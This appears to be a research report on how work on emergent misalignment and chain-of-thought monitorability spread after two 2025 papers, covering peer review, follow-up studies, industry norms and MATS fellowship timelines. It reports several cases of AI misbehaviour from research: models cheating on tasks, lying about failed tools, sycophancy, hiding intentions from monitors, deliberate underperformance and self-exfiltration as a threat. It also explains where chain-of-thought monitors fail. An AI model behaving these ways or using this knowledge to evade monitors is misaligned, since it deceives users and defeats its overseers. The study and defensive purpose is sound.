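The more sceptical of the referees objected to the name because "emergence" has an established meaning in the study of complex systems, and suggested "narrow-to-wide misalignment" instead. The team answered that changing the term would be impractical because later publications already used it. When this didn't persuade the referee, the team argued that language-model researchers already call an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. That defence fits poorly with *Model Organisms*, which found misalignment in even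 the smallest models, though it also reports a weak trend with size. The Nature article kept the term in the text but not in the title.

The same referee thought earlier work had largely explained the effect. Researchers had shown in 2024 that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, so fine-tuning on a narrow dataset could easily disturb refusals everywhere. The team replied that losing refusals is a different problem, since its insecure-code models still tend to refuse. It added that the lead author of the 2024 paper had since written his own follow-up on emergent misalignment without mentioning any such connection. The reply about refusals is convincing, because a broken refusal mechanism can't explain why a model proposes a murder to someone who only asked for marriage advice.

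### Preprints and peer review

The founding paper went through peer review twice, first for ICML and then for Nature.

| Event | Date | Months since the preprint |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint | February 2025 | 0 |
| Nature receives the manuscript | 18 April 2025 | 2 |
| Six follow-ups appear in one month | June 2025 | 4 |
| ICML | 13–19 July 2025 | 5 |
| Nature accepts the article | 19 November 2025 | 9 |
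| Nature publishes it online | 14 January 2026 | 11 |

The team's slides for its ICML talk already listed four follow-up papers and two blog posts. Nature took seven months to accept the manuscript and another eight weeks to publish it. Anyone who waited for the journal version before starting would have been about seven months behind the first follow-ups.

The Nature article includes experiments on base models and on how misalignment develops during training, which the team ran after submitting the ICML paper. The referees also prompted the team to add the temperature test and new controls for an experiment in which GPT-4o learned to continue sequences of "evil" numbers.

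The largest request was for evidence from more subjects, and the team responded mostly by citing other people's preprints. The sceptical referee objected that these results were not in the paper itself and had not been peer-reviewed. According to the team's reply, the editor confirmed that citing the follow-up work was enough. The other main referee saw the amount of follow-up work as a sign of the paper's significance and recommended acceptance. The follow-up work therefore helped the paper through review, although much of it had not yet been reviewed itself.

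The follow-ups then went through the same process. OpenAI's paper, by Wang and colleagues, came out as a preprint in June 2025 and appeared in 2026 at ICLR, another leading conference, with two more authors. By then newcomers had to plan around the many papers already published. In *Chasing Emergent Misalignment, Part 2*, a blogger with a small computing budget reports that two new papers covered much of the original plan before the first experiment ran. The blogger kept Turner and colleagues' datasets and switched to a narrower question, how to detect the misalignment early in training.

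## Chain-of-thought monitorability before and after the July 2025 position paper

The position paper on chain-of-thought (CoT) monitorability appeared in mid-July 2025. It contained no new experiment, whereas research on emergent misalignment began with a result that surprised the field. What was new was who signed it. Of the 41 authors, 22 worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, and six at the UK's AI Security Institute. Many of them were in effect asking their own employers to protect CoT monitorability, which ordinary engineering decisions could destroy.

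### Why hard tasks may leave a readable trace

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) starts from a limit on how language models compute. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. It can get back to an earlier layer only if the model writes a token, which the model then processes from the first layer when it produces the next token.

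Suppose a model can do at most ten reasoning steps in one pass when each step depends on the last. A task with 50 such steps then takes at least five passes, and the model has to write something down between them, using the chain of thought as its working memory.

This shows only that the text must contain some of the reasoning. A model could still use ordinary words with private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly don't, because they learned language from human writing and tend to use it the way people do. Their term "externalised reasoning property" means that on hard enough tasks a transformer must use its chain of thought, and that people can understand that chain of thought by default.

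Models also write out their reasoning when they don't need to. "Chain of Thought Monitorability" calls this a propensity, as opposed to a necessity, and describes it as less reliable because a model that only tends to write out its reasoning could stop, for example if it learns that someone is reading it.

The way companies train reasoning models also makes their chains of thought easier to monitor. In reinforcement learning, the developer typically rewards the final answer and not the reasoning, so the chain of thought can contain things that training would punish in an answer. In earlier experiments, models wrote "Let's hack" before cheating, or explained that they were transferring money because a website had told them to. When an older chatbot is asked to think step by step, its training pushes it to look harmless in its reasoning as much as in the rest of its output.

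The weakest step in the argument is the inference from hard tasks to dangerous ones. Korbak and colleagues expect many of the worst harms to require extended reasoning, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model copying itself out of a company's servers. But they leave open whether this holds in general. If people routinely give AI systems authority over high-stakes decisions, one bad action may be enough to cause serious harm, and choosing it may take little reasoning. A model could also keep the incriminating part of its reasoning internal and write out only the rest.

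### Four ways to lose it, and what the authors asked for

The paper describes four developments that could make chains of thought less informative:

- Companies may scale up reinforcement learning until the reasoning drifts away from readable English, since a reward for correct answers gives a model no reason to stay legible.
- Developers may train the reasoning directly, to make it shorter or more polite for instance, and so teach the model to write text that reflects its decisions less well.
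- Pressure may reach the reasoning indirectly. The same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good can change the reasoning as well. Developers who use a monitor to find and fix cheating may also, over several training runs, select for cheating that the monitor misses.
- New architectures may let models reason at length in lists of numbers, with no need to write any of it as text.

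"Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety" calls for researchers to test how readable a model's reasoning is, how much the model can do without it, whether changing the text changes the answer, and how often a monitor catches real misbehaviour. It also asks which kinds of training damage monitorability, how to build better monitors, and how good monitoring must be before anyone relies on it.

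*Chain of Thought Monitorability: A New and Fragile Opportunity for AI Safety* recommended that developers create good evaluations of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the reports that companies release with new models), and use the scores when deciding how to train models and whether to deploy them. For example, a company might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability fell during training.

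Korbak and colleagues did not demand that developers leave the chain of thought alone in all circumstances. They found it plausible, though far from clear, that supervising a model's reasoning could make the model substantially safer, and a firm commitment to preserve monitorability might rule out such supervision. They also declined to say whether companies should show users the full reasoning. Users could report problems, but a company embarrassed by its model's reasoning would be tempted to train it to look respectable.

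### What came first

The idea of monitoring a model's chain of thought was about three years old when the position paper appeared in July 2025. In 2022 Tamera Lanham, writing about externalised reasoning oversight, proposed automated tools that would scan a deployed model's reasoning for things its overseers disapproved of. In November 2023 Naihin and colleagues built such a monitor in *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*. It read the "thoughts" and actions of the agent AutoGPT, and it caught unsafe behaviour better when its input included the thoughts.

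Little followed for more than a year, most likely because models didn't yet depend on their reasoning enough for it to matter much. After OpenAI announced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, researchers had systems that routinely reasoned at length.

OpenAI's *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, from March 2025, found that a monitor that read the chain of thought caught cheating more effectively than one that saw only actions, but that training against such a monitor could teach a model to hide its intentions. Both points became part of the July position paper's argument. That spring Anthropic published *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, which tested models by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer D. If the model switches to D and never mentions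 the professor, its stated reasoning has left out something that affected the answer.

The position paper came four months after OpenAI's study. A paper with 41 authors from rival companies takes time to draft and approve, so the conversations behind it were probably under way by the time OpenAI published, or soon after.

### Counting the 2025 list on either side of July

The 17 outputs that Arb Research lists under CoT monitoring for 2025 divide as follows.

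| Date | Outputs | Items |
|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 6 | OpenAI's March paper and the blog post about it; Anthropic's study of hints; a study of faithfulness in DeepSeek R1; *CoT Red-Handed*; a paper on teaching models to admit reward hacking |
| Early July 2025 | 1 | A Google DeepMind paper on whether models can evade monitors |
| Mid-July 2025 | 1 | The position paper |
| August to November 2025 | 6 | METR's study; Google DeepMind's pragmatic measure; the safety case roadmap; three papers on hidden reasoning or hidden cheating |
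| Either side of the paper | 3 | A July progress update from a group called Aether, and two others |

Six of the 17 outputs predate July, and at least seven predate the position paper. Three others have uncertain dates and could raise that to ten. Arb Research's window covers about seven and a half months before the paper and four and a half after it. If all three uncertain outputs came later, the monthly rate roughly doubled after the paper, from 0.9 to 2.0. If all three came earlier, the rate stayed at about 1.3.

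Even a doubling would be hard to attribute to the paper, because reasoning models were spreading through the industry in the same months and would have attracted researchers anyway. Some of the projects that came out in the autumn must also have been in progress by July. The clearest case is METR's study, which came out on 8 August, less than four weeks after the position paper, which METR's Elizabeth Barnes had co-written.

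The position paper's authors came from most of the organizations with the staff and models to respond to it, including METR, Redwood Research, Apollo Research, Truthful AI and the large AI companies. This makes it difficult to say who counts as an outsider.

| Later work | Date | Months after the position paper | Shares authors or employers with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's study of unfaithful reasoning | 8 August 2025 | 1 | Yes |
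| Roadmap for safety cases | 23 October 2025 | 3 | No |
| OpenAI's evaluations | 18 December 2025 | 5 | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum brief | 27 January 2026 | 6 | Issued by an industry body |

The roadmap is the best available marker of a first outside response, since its author refers to the position paper's call for research and builds on it. That puts the lag at about three months. Several large companies wrote the position paper together, so the first paper from a second company can't serve as a milestone here.

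Some of the staffing came from people who already worked on the subject changing employers. Korbak was at AISI in July but appears as an OpenAI researcher in *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk that FAR.AI posted in November (Korbak, 2025). Benjamin Arnav, the first author of *CoT Red-Handed*, co-authored OpenAI's evaluation paper in December.

### Incomplete reasoning can still be useful

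Anthropic's result looks like bad news for monitoring. If models leave out things that influenced them, why would anyone trust the text?

In METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, Amy Deng and her co-authors used open-ended problems instead of multiple-choice questions, which makes a model less likely to reach the hinted answer by chance. The important distinction is whether the model needs its reasoning. A model can follow a hint that says "the answer is D" without thinking, and so without leaving a trace. A hint that takes several steps to decode is harder to use without a trace, because the model has to work through those steps. Google DeepMind's July paper made the same distinction and found that models struggled to hide reasoning they needed unless they had considerable help or training.

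A second contribution from Google DeepMind, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, proposed a measure that is practical to run often. Another language model grades the reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains what a person would need to reach the same answer). The scores are useful for spotting drift between successive versions of a model, but they can't establish that the text caused the answer, because a fluent justification made up afterwards could score well on both.

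In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz (2025) proposed a formal safety argument with two parts. A developer first shows that the model can't cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought, and then that a monitor would notice any reasoning that could enable one. The chain of thought doesn't have to be complete or accurate about everything else, as long as the model can't hide the dangerous reasoning from the monitor.

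Both parts are harder than they sound. For the first, it is not enough to stop a model from writing in its reasoning space, because the model can reason in the answer itself, and even meaningless filler tokens can give it room for extra computation. A model might also deliberately underperform in the test. The second part has to hold even for a model that has read about ways to encode its thoughts, including in research papers. Schulz therefore thinks that if any prompt lets a model evade the monitor, a developer should assume the model can do so once it is widely used. He laid out the technical requirements as a dependency tree and set up prediction markets on some of them, beginning with whether the best AI systems will still be reasoning models when the argument is needed.

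### OpenAI's attempt at a standard measure

The most extensive answer to the call for measurement is OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a suite of 13 evaluations in 24 environments. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, gives the details. Monitorability, as measured there, depends on the monitor as well as the model that writes the chain of thought, so an honest chain of thought in French is unmonitorable if the monitor doesn't know French.

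The monitorability score is the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. A monitor that flags at random scores 0.25, and one that catches 90% of bad cases and clears 90% of harmless ones scores 0.81, however common the bad cases are. Under the usual F1 score, the second monitor would get 0.90 if half of all cases were bad but about 0.15 if only 1% were, so a model could appear to become less monitorable just because it misbehaved less.

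The evaluations come in three kinds:

- Intervention tests change something in the prompt, such as adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer.
- Process tests use mathematics and physics problems with few known routes to the solution. If the model answers correctly, the monitor should find one of those routes in its reasoning.
- Outcome tests use behaviour that can be checked independently. If a coding task is impossible and the tests pass anyway, the model must have cheated, and the monitor should have noticed.

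Intervention tests can't identify which individual answers a hint caused, so they can overstate a monitor's true positive rate. In one of the paper's examples, a model guesses among four options, so it picks the hinted answer 25% of the time without a hint. When given the hint, it follows it 80% of the time and guesses otherwise, which brings the total to 85%. The researchers know only that the hint raised the rate by 60 points, so they infer that it caused at least 60/85 (71%) of the hinted answers. They give a monitor a perfect true positive rate if it flags that share. The hint actually caused 80/85 (94%), so the monitor could miss a quarter of the real instances and still get a perfect score.

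Guan and colleagues found that most leading models were fairly monitorable. Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor, and a monitor given only the chain of thought did much better than one given only actions and final answers. OpenAI's o3-mini offered the best balance between monitorability and reasoning length, followed by GPT-5, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst.

That ranking provides little information about OpenAI's main competitors. It covers only tests that need no tools. It also leaves out Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 models, because Google and Anthropic gave outsiders only summaries of the models' reasoning. The only competing models it includes are one older Claude model, Kimi K2 Thinking and a small DeepSeek model.

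The weak results fit the argument about necessity. In one environment the model's tools fail, and it can either admit this or claim to have finished the job. The researchers found cases where the reasoning showed no sign of the lie, probably because such a simple lie takes no planning. Monitorability was also very low in one test of sycophancy, where the model judges who is in the wrong in a personal dispute and may side with the user. If these failures are typical, monitoring works better against elaborate misconduct than against the small acts of dishonesty that users are more likely to encounter.

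OpenAI also tested two of the feared causes of declining monitorability. In two of its large reinforcement learning runs, monitorability rose early and then changed little. Two runs are too few to be conclusive, and the company said much larger ones might still reduce it.

The other test was of model size, because a bigger model can do more reasoning per token without writing it down. OpenAI trained a family of models spanning a hundredfold range of pretraining compute and compared them at equal capability. A small model that reasoned for longer could nearly match a large one that reasoned briefly, and it was much easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra compute and slight loss of capability a "monitorability tax". It trained each model only once, and one was well off the trend, so the size of the tax is uncertain.

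Asking the model follow-up questions, such as whether it had done "something sketchy", also helped. Most of the gain came from reading the model's new reasoning, and much less from its direct reply.

People outside OpenAI who reran some of the released tests in 2026 encountered practical problems. With three smaller DeepSeek models, the hint had a strong enough effect to keep only 16 to 24% of the questions in two standard datasets and 3 to 5% in a third. The questions kept also differed between models, so their scores weren't directly comparable. Some of the "impossible" coding tasks could be solved. One limited solutions to 96 characters, and a model found a valid one in 93, which the test would have recorded as cheating.

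*When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, presented at ICML in 2026, introduces a benchmark of nine tasks meant to find cases where monitoring fails. Leading models and human readers frequently did no better than chance, but the tasks were chosen to be hard, so their results don't show how often monitoring fails in general. In what appears to be the same work, a MATS fellowship project, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues found that simple classifiers trained on the model's activations or on word frequencies often beat a language model given few or no examples. This suggests that reading the chain of thought misses some useful information.

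### From recommendations to company reports

The position paper's influence is clearest in companies' joint public statements. In 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, published a brief titled *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The brief cites the position paper and recommends four norms that closely follow it: publish evaluations and report the results in model cards, avoid training the reasoning to "look nice", prefer architectures that have to reason in text, and treat monitorability as a key safety feature.

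Six months is quick for a trade body to endorse a research agenda, though several of its members' employees had written this one. The norms are also easy to follow, since two of them begin "all else equal" and the Forum adds that other considerations may override its recommendations. The Forum went further than Korbak and colleagues, who took no position on making models' reasoning public. It declined to recommend the practice, to avoid pressuring developers to clean up that reasoning.

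That reason is sound, but it leaves outsiders dependent on the companies' own tests. OpenAI's researchers faced the same obstacle and couldn't evaluate newer Gemini and Claude models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, another ICML paper from 2026, proposes a compromise in which developers give selected third parties access to the reasoning and publish four indicators. These are the naturalness of the reasoning text, its faithfulness, how often a monitor detects problems, and how much the monitor gains from seeing the reasoning.

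The paper's audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them reported all four indicators. Each indicator had been reported by at least one developer, however, so all four can be measured. A year after the position paper, developers had only partly met its second request, which was for regular publication in system cards. OpenAI has since promised to report results from its test suite in future system cards and to add them to some earlier ones. If other companies use their own tests instead, readers will be able to follow each company's models over time but will struggle to compare companies.

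### When the property starts to fade

In September 2026, 14 months after the position paper, OpenAI said that the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra had decreased. The company was already using CoT monitors as a safeguard, to look for risky actions and signs of misalignment while it trained and tested the model, which it considers capable enough in cybersecurity to be dangerous.

It is consistent with the results from December 2025, which covered two earlier training runs and came with a warning about larger ones. Monitoring Astra may still be useful, since a monitor can get worse and still catch a good deal. The remedy depends on the cause. If a larger model is doing more of its thinking internally, the developer could use a smaller one that reasons for longer and accept the monitorability tax. If training has put pressure on the reasoning, the developer can try to remove the pressure or return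 to an earlier version. Neither remedy would help much with an architecture that no longer needs to reason in text.

A decline of this kind could weaken Schulz's safety argument in two ways. If a model can do more without its chain of thought, it is harder to show that the model is harmless without it, and if the reasoning is harder to read, the monitor can catch less.

Measurements of how well a monitor reads one generation of models may be worthless for the next, so researchers will have to repeat them. OpenAI's evaluations should stay useful longer because they can also score monitors that read a model's actions or activations. Findings about which training choices make reasoning less readable are the most urgent, since developers can act on them only while the reasoning is still readable.

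## Fellowship programmes and how quickly a mentor can open a stream

A fellowship programme can put people on a new idea without anyone founding a team or creating a permanent job. The programme already has applicants, an office and stipends, so a mentor mostly has to choose the topic. Dates published by MATS, which runs in Berkeley and London, show that newly recruited fellows could start on emergent misalignment a little under four months after the preprint appeared in late February 2025. They could start on chain-of-thought (CoT) monitorability almost six months after the paper on it appeared that July. Fellows already in the programme could switch much sooner.

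### From mentor application to extension

A cohort passes through five stages:

1. Researchers apply to be mentors. For winter 2024–25, 87 people applied and together asked for about 223 fellows, though MATS expected to take only 80.
2. Advisors rate the would-be mentors. That winter MATS used 12 advisors from nonprofits, company safety teams, think tanks and funders. It accepted applicants who scored 7 out of 10 or more, and some who scored between 5 and 7 to keep the research varied.
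3. MATS advertises the streams, and candidates answer each mentor's own questions. Some of these tasks took about ten hours in 2024, according to MATS's *Program Overview*.
4. Fellows work full-time for 10 to 12 weeks and meet their mentor for at least an hour a week. They write a research plan partway through and present their work at the end.
5. Fellows who do well can continue in an extension, which typically starts about two weeks later. It lasted four months in 2024 and now lasts 6 to 12.

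The programme doubled in size in three years, and the number of mentors grew much faster than the number of fellows.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2023 | 60 | 15 | 4.0 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 20–23 | about 3 |
| Summer 2024 | about 90 | 40 | 2.3 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 80–90 | about 55 | about 1.5 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026 | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

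Most of these figures come from MATS's accounts of its summer cohorts from 2023 to 2026. The fellow numbers for winter 2024–25 come from a recruitment notice by MATS (2025), and the mentor figure is a reader's count of the names on the website. MATS's *Winter 2026* gives no numbers for that cohort.

A cohort with more mentors per fellow can cover more topics, with fewer people on each. The last column makes the change look larger than it is, because many mentors now supervise jointly. In winter 2024–25 the typical fellow still shared a mentor with two others.

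For summer 2025, MATS received 115 applications from would-be mentors and ended up with 57 mentors. A researcher with a new idea is therefore more likely to be delayed by competition for a limited number of places than by a general shortage of mentors.

The advisors have some influence over which agendas get those places. In winter 2023–24, 52% of the fellows' presentations featured interpretability research. A year later, MATS accepted a smaller share of the mentor applicants working on interpretability than of those working on evaluations or on oversight and control. This change in selection came roughly a year after Redwood Research's founding paper on control, so it probably helped that agenda find people. The shift was smaller among fellows than among mentors, because interpretability mentors received more than their share of fellows.

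One reader of MATS's account complained that outsiders could not judge the system from summary statistics, such as the number of advisors interested in AI control. MATS later named some advisors. It also said it gave extra weight to specialists when choosing mentors for neglected areas. This weighting helps a small agenda that already has a few respected researchers, but a two-month-old idea may have no specialists to vouch for it.

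### Two papers and two calendars

The emergent misalignment preprint came out about three weeks before MATS opened its main application round for summer 2025 on 19 March. In late 2024, MATS had expected to open the round in January. The delay meant that a mentor who already had a place could still add the new topic to the stream's description. Most applications closed on 18 April, and the programme ran from 16 June to 22 August, according to MATS's announcement.

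The position paper on CoT monitorability appeared in mid-July, four weeks into the summer cohort's projects. MATS announced a 2 October deadline for applications to the next cohort. That cohort's research phase began on 5 January 2026, judging by the dates Nanda gave for his own stream in *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*.

| Step | After the emergent misalignment preprint | After the CoT position paper |
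|---|---|---|
| Current cohort's main phase ends | 2 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Current fellows begin their extension | 7 weeks | about 7 weeks |
| Most applications for the next cohort close | 7 weeks | 11 weeks |
| New fellows start | 16 weeks | 25 weeks |
| New fellows finish the main phase | about 25 weeks | 36 weeks |

The shortest lag before a newly recruited fellow could present work was about six months for emergent misalignment and more than eight for CoT monitorability. The difference came from the timing of the papers relative to application deadlines, not from the ideas themselves. If the July paper had come out just before the April deadline, applicants could have chosen the topic and started in eight weeks, but if it had come out just after, the wait would have been 37 weeks.

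Fellows already in the programme could start on a new agenda much sooner. When the emergent misalignment preprint appeared, the winter cohort had more than two weeks of its main phase left. According to MATS's timetable, the winter extension then ran from 14 April to 2 August. A fellow who changed topic at the start of the extension would have had about two months to produce one of the six follow-ups that came out in June. The summer cohort had even more fellows who could work on CoT monitorability, since 75 of its 98 stayed on.

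Fellows don't always need to switch, because some mentors leave the choice of project until the cohort arrives. In a large joint stream for summer 2026, dozens of researchers from Anthropic, Redwood Research, OpenAI and elsewhere pitched projects at the start. Fellows had about a week to try some out, and MATS assigned fellows to projects from the second week. Anthropic's mentors had held similar pitching sessions in an earlier cohort. An idea published in early June could therefore have several people working on it full-time before the end of the month.

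### Three cohorts a year, but a longer selection process

In 2026 MATS moved from two cohorts a year to three, which should have shortened mentors' wait for new fellows, but the time between the application deadline and the start date also grew.

| Cohort | Applications due | Start | Weeks between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | 7 April 2024 | 17 June 2024 | 10 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 6 October 2024 | 6 January 2025 | 13 |
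| Summer 2025 | 18 April 2025 | 16 June 2025 | 8 |
| Winter 2026 | 2 October 2025 | 5 January 2026 | 14 |
| Summer 2026 | 18 January 2026 | June 2026 | 19 or more |
| Autumn 2026 | 7 June 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 16 |
| Winter 2027 | 6 September 2026 | 19 January 2027 | 19 |

The last three rows use MATS's summer notice, MATS's announcement of its first autumn cohort and MATS's winter notice.

If ideas appear at random times and a programme has n evenly spaced deadlines a year, the average wait for the next deadline is 6/n months. Adding the gap between deadline and start gives the estimated total wait. With two cohorts a year and the gaps of winter 2024–25 and summer 2025, this is 3 + 2.5 = 5.5 months. With three cohorts and the gaps in the last three rows, it is 2 + 4.2 = 6.2 months. The extra cohort added places for fellows, but it didn't shorten the wait for ideas that need new recruits.

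Much of the extra time goes into selection. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026, the first cohort with a central review, and MATS made about 120 offers. For winter 2027, MATS planned central assessments in September, a mentor review from October to early November, and offers by mid-November. Successful applicants would then wait another two months to start.

The scoring may also favour established topics, because hardly anyone has direct experience of a new agenda. In 2026, research skills made up half of an empirical applicant's score, and MATS multiplied that half by 1, 0.85 or 0.6 depending on how closely the applicant's experience matched the streams. Someone with 80 out of 100 for research skills would get 40 points towards the total with directly relevant experience, but only 24 with distant experience. The disadvantage is small if MATS counts work in neighbouring areas as direct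 experience, and mentors still make their own rankings afterwards.

Mentors need to plan even further ahead. In August 2026, MATS was inviting mentor applications for its winter and summer 2027 cohorts, about five and ten months before they started. An established mentor can change topic in that time, but someone who wants to start mentoring because of a new paper has to apply and be rated first.

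### Which agendas had streams

Old mentor pages show what individual streams offered, although many streams cover several agendas. MATS's *AI Interpretability* and *AI Oversight + Control* pages don't state their cohort, but the first refers to work that fellows did in 2024, so winter 2024–25 is the most likely date. The later entries come from MATS's summer 2026 list and its list of empirical streams for autumn 2026.

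| Cohort | Sparse autoencoders | AI control | Emergent misalignment | CoT monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 (probably) | Lee Sharkey, Arthur Conmy, Adrià Garriga-Alonso | Buck Shlegeris; David Lindner; Ethan Perez with Fabien Roger and others | Not yet published | Lindner offers monitoring of deceptive reasoning, without using the term |
| Summer 2026 | Not named | A dedicated control stream; the large joint stream | Not named | The dedicated control stream |
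| Autumn 2026 | Not named | Redwood Research, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Not named | Google DeepMind; streams on monitoring |

Fellows seem to have started working on control before institutions outside Redwood set up dedicated teams. If the date of the mentor page is right, Shlegeris's fellows started by January 2025, 13 months after Redwood's founding paper. MATS also lists a control paper, *Adaptive Deployment of Untrusted LLMs Reduces Distributed Threats*, among the research of its summer 2024 cohort, which began six months after the founding paper. The first evidence of a dedicated control team outside Redwood comes later, from the UK's AI Security Institute, which had one by February 2025.

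Fellows could choose CoT monitoring as a topic before the July 2025 paper called for more of it. Lindner, of Google DeepMind, had offered projects on using a small model to spot deceptive reasoning in a larger model's output, and on whether models could hide such reasoning. The first stream to use the word "monitorability" may date from summer 2026, 11 months after the paper, but the work had begun before the term caught on.

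No stream was named after emergent misalignment, although it produced follow-up papers faster than the other three agendas. One likely reason is that the experiments were cheap and short enough to fit inside a broader stream. The joint stream of summer 2026 covered "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave in order to study them, and emergent misalignment would fit there. A search for named streams would therefore miss most of the fellows who worked on it.

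The first sparse autoencoder (SAE) work at MATS came before the agenda's default start date, so in this case fellows helped found the agenda. Sharkey, who co-wrote Conjecture's interim report, said on his mentor page that a collaboration during an earlier MATS round had led to the September 2023 paper by Cunningham and colleagues. The collaboration had formed through EleutherAI's interpretability channel.

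Streams can also drop a method quickly. Sharkey now offers research that builds on parameter decomposition, which breaks down a model's weights instead of its activations (MATS, *Lee Sharkey*). In August 2025 Nanda told applicants that SAEs were useful but that it was easy to waste effort on them when a simpler method would do. Both mentors could change direction by advertising different work to the next cohort, without having to close a team.

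### Fellows as authors

Daniel Tan, a MATS fellow, was the second of eight authors on Betley and colleagues' founding paper on emergent misalignment. At least two founding papers therefore have roots in MATS, this one and the paper by Cunningham and colleagues.

Nobody appears to have counted how many of the emergent misalignment follow-ups had fellows as authors, but the publication dates suggest that few came from the main phase of the summer 2025 cohort, which started on 16 June. Of the 15 follow-ups on the founding team's list, one came out in April and six in June, so those seven were almost certainly not main-phase projects. Fellows would have had to work unusually fast to publish any of the five from July, and only the three from August allowed a realistic amount of time. New summer recruits therefore probably account for at most a fifth of the list through their main-phase work.

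Other fellows could have written some of the earlier papers. Winter fellows were in their extension from April. Nanda also admits fellows separately and earlier, and his applications for summer 2025 had closed by the time the main round opened in March. For the following cohort, he took about 32 people into a five-week online phase that ended with a two-week research sprint in pairs, and he planned to select about eight for the main phase. If the spring schedule was similar, some of his trainees could have tried out an idea from the February preprint months before the official start in June. Of the people he didn't select in the summer 2025 round, he helped eight to ten write papers based on their sprints, and five others found another MATS mentor.

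The record for SAEs is easier to read. MATS lists at least three SAE papers from its summer 2024 cohort, and all three had two fellows among their authors:

- *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, by Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda, lets the number of active features vary between pieces of text.
- *Interpretability as Compression*, by Kola Ayonrinde, Michael Pearce and Lee Sharkey, judges an SAE by how concisely it explains a model's activations.
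- *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, by Adam Karvonen, Can Rager, Samuel Marks and Nanda, tests whether SAEs can remove a chosen concept.

These fellows started in June 2024, eight months after Anthropic's first SAE paper, so MATS was adding people to an agenda that the large companies had already taken up. One fellow, Joshua Engels, also worked on the case against SAEs, as a co-author of the probing study by Kantamneni and colleagues.

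MATS lists only papers with fellows among their authors, so its lists can't show what share of an agenda's literature came from the programme. To estimate that share fairly, a researcher would need to start from a complete list of follow-up papers and check every author.

### Fellows compared with existing staff

Fellowships may not be the fastest way to staff a new idea, because employees of a safety team can change topic the day after reading a paper if their manager lets them. OpenAI published its study of emergent misalignment on 18 June 2025, two days after the summer MATS cohort began. METR published its study of CoT monitoring less than four weeks after the position paper, though it must have started the project earlier. Members of Google DeepMind's safety team mostly choose their own projects, so they could move towards control without an application round.

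A mentor with current fellows may be able to staff a new agenda about as quickly by asking a fellow as by asking a colleague, and the fellow often has fewer other commitments. But the fellow may not be free to switch. Two weeks before a final presentation, for example, most people would rather finish their current project.

For someone who needs more people, a fellowship isn't obviously faster than hiring. MATS took 8 to 19 weeks from application deadline to start in the cohorts above, and Google DeepMind reported a couple of months or more from application to offer. The main advantage of a fellowship is that it runs on a regular schedule and commits nobody to a permanent salary. Google DeepMind expected only one public hiring round in 2025, while MATS admitted about a hundred people that summer and opened applications for another cohort soon afterwards.

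Mentoring also makes good use of an experienced researcher's time. Shlegeris and Roger expected to spend two to three hours a week on each fellow. At that rate, a mentor with three fellows spends six to nine hours a week and gets about 120 hours of research in return. But in winter 2023–24, 95% of surveyed mentors said that taking another fellow would have slowed their own projects.

Newcomers also produce less useful work per hour at first. Five of Nanda's eight fellows in summer 2025 had little previous experience of this kind of interpretability, though he thought they were doing very well by the halfway point. Lindner recommends that most fellows choose one of his own fairly concrete projects, because they can start the technical work sooner and usually get a better result. Fellows are therefore more likely to help an agenda that already has clear experiments to run than one where nobody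 yet knows what the experiments should be.

Ten weeks is also a short time for research. Lindner strongly prefers applicants who want to stay for the extension, because he expects most projects to need it. Perez accepts only applicants who are at least 25% likely to continue full-time afterwards, typically for another four to six months. In MATS's review of its 2024 extension, fellows said that they had only begun to build momentum when the main phase ended and were far from publishable results. A new fellow who started on emergent misalignment in June 2025 might therefore have presented work in August and published it in the winter, when the founding paper was almost a year old.

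### Other programmes

Several other fellowship programmes are smaller or more specialised than MATS. SPAR offers part-time, remote projects, while LASR Labs and Pivotal are based in London. The Anthropic Fellows Program places people with the company's researchers, and Constellation, the Bay Area workspace, runs Astra.

Other fellowship programmes shorten the wait for a new agenda only if their intakes fall between those of MATS. In winter 2023–24 Constellation ran Astra at the same time as MATS, so someone with a new idea in February would have just missed both. The programmes also compete for mentors. Some MATS mentors that winter said they would otherwise have mentored somewhere else, so adding up every programme's places would overstate how much new supervision the programmes provide.

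Fellows can eventually ease that shortage by becoming mentors. Nina Panickssery was a fellow in summer 2023, joined Anthropic and then became a mentor, according to MATS's interpretability page. Conmy went from MATS to Google DeepMind and then offered his own stream. This process takes at least a year or so, which is too slow to help with the first follow-ups, but the new mentors can still affect an agenda that lasts.

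Very short courses can be faster than any of these. The ARENA students who repaired misaligned models did so in a one-week project, without a stream or a separate application for the topic. Such projects are a quick way to find out whether an idea is worth more time, but nobody is paid to continue the work afterwards.

### What happens to the fellows

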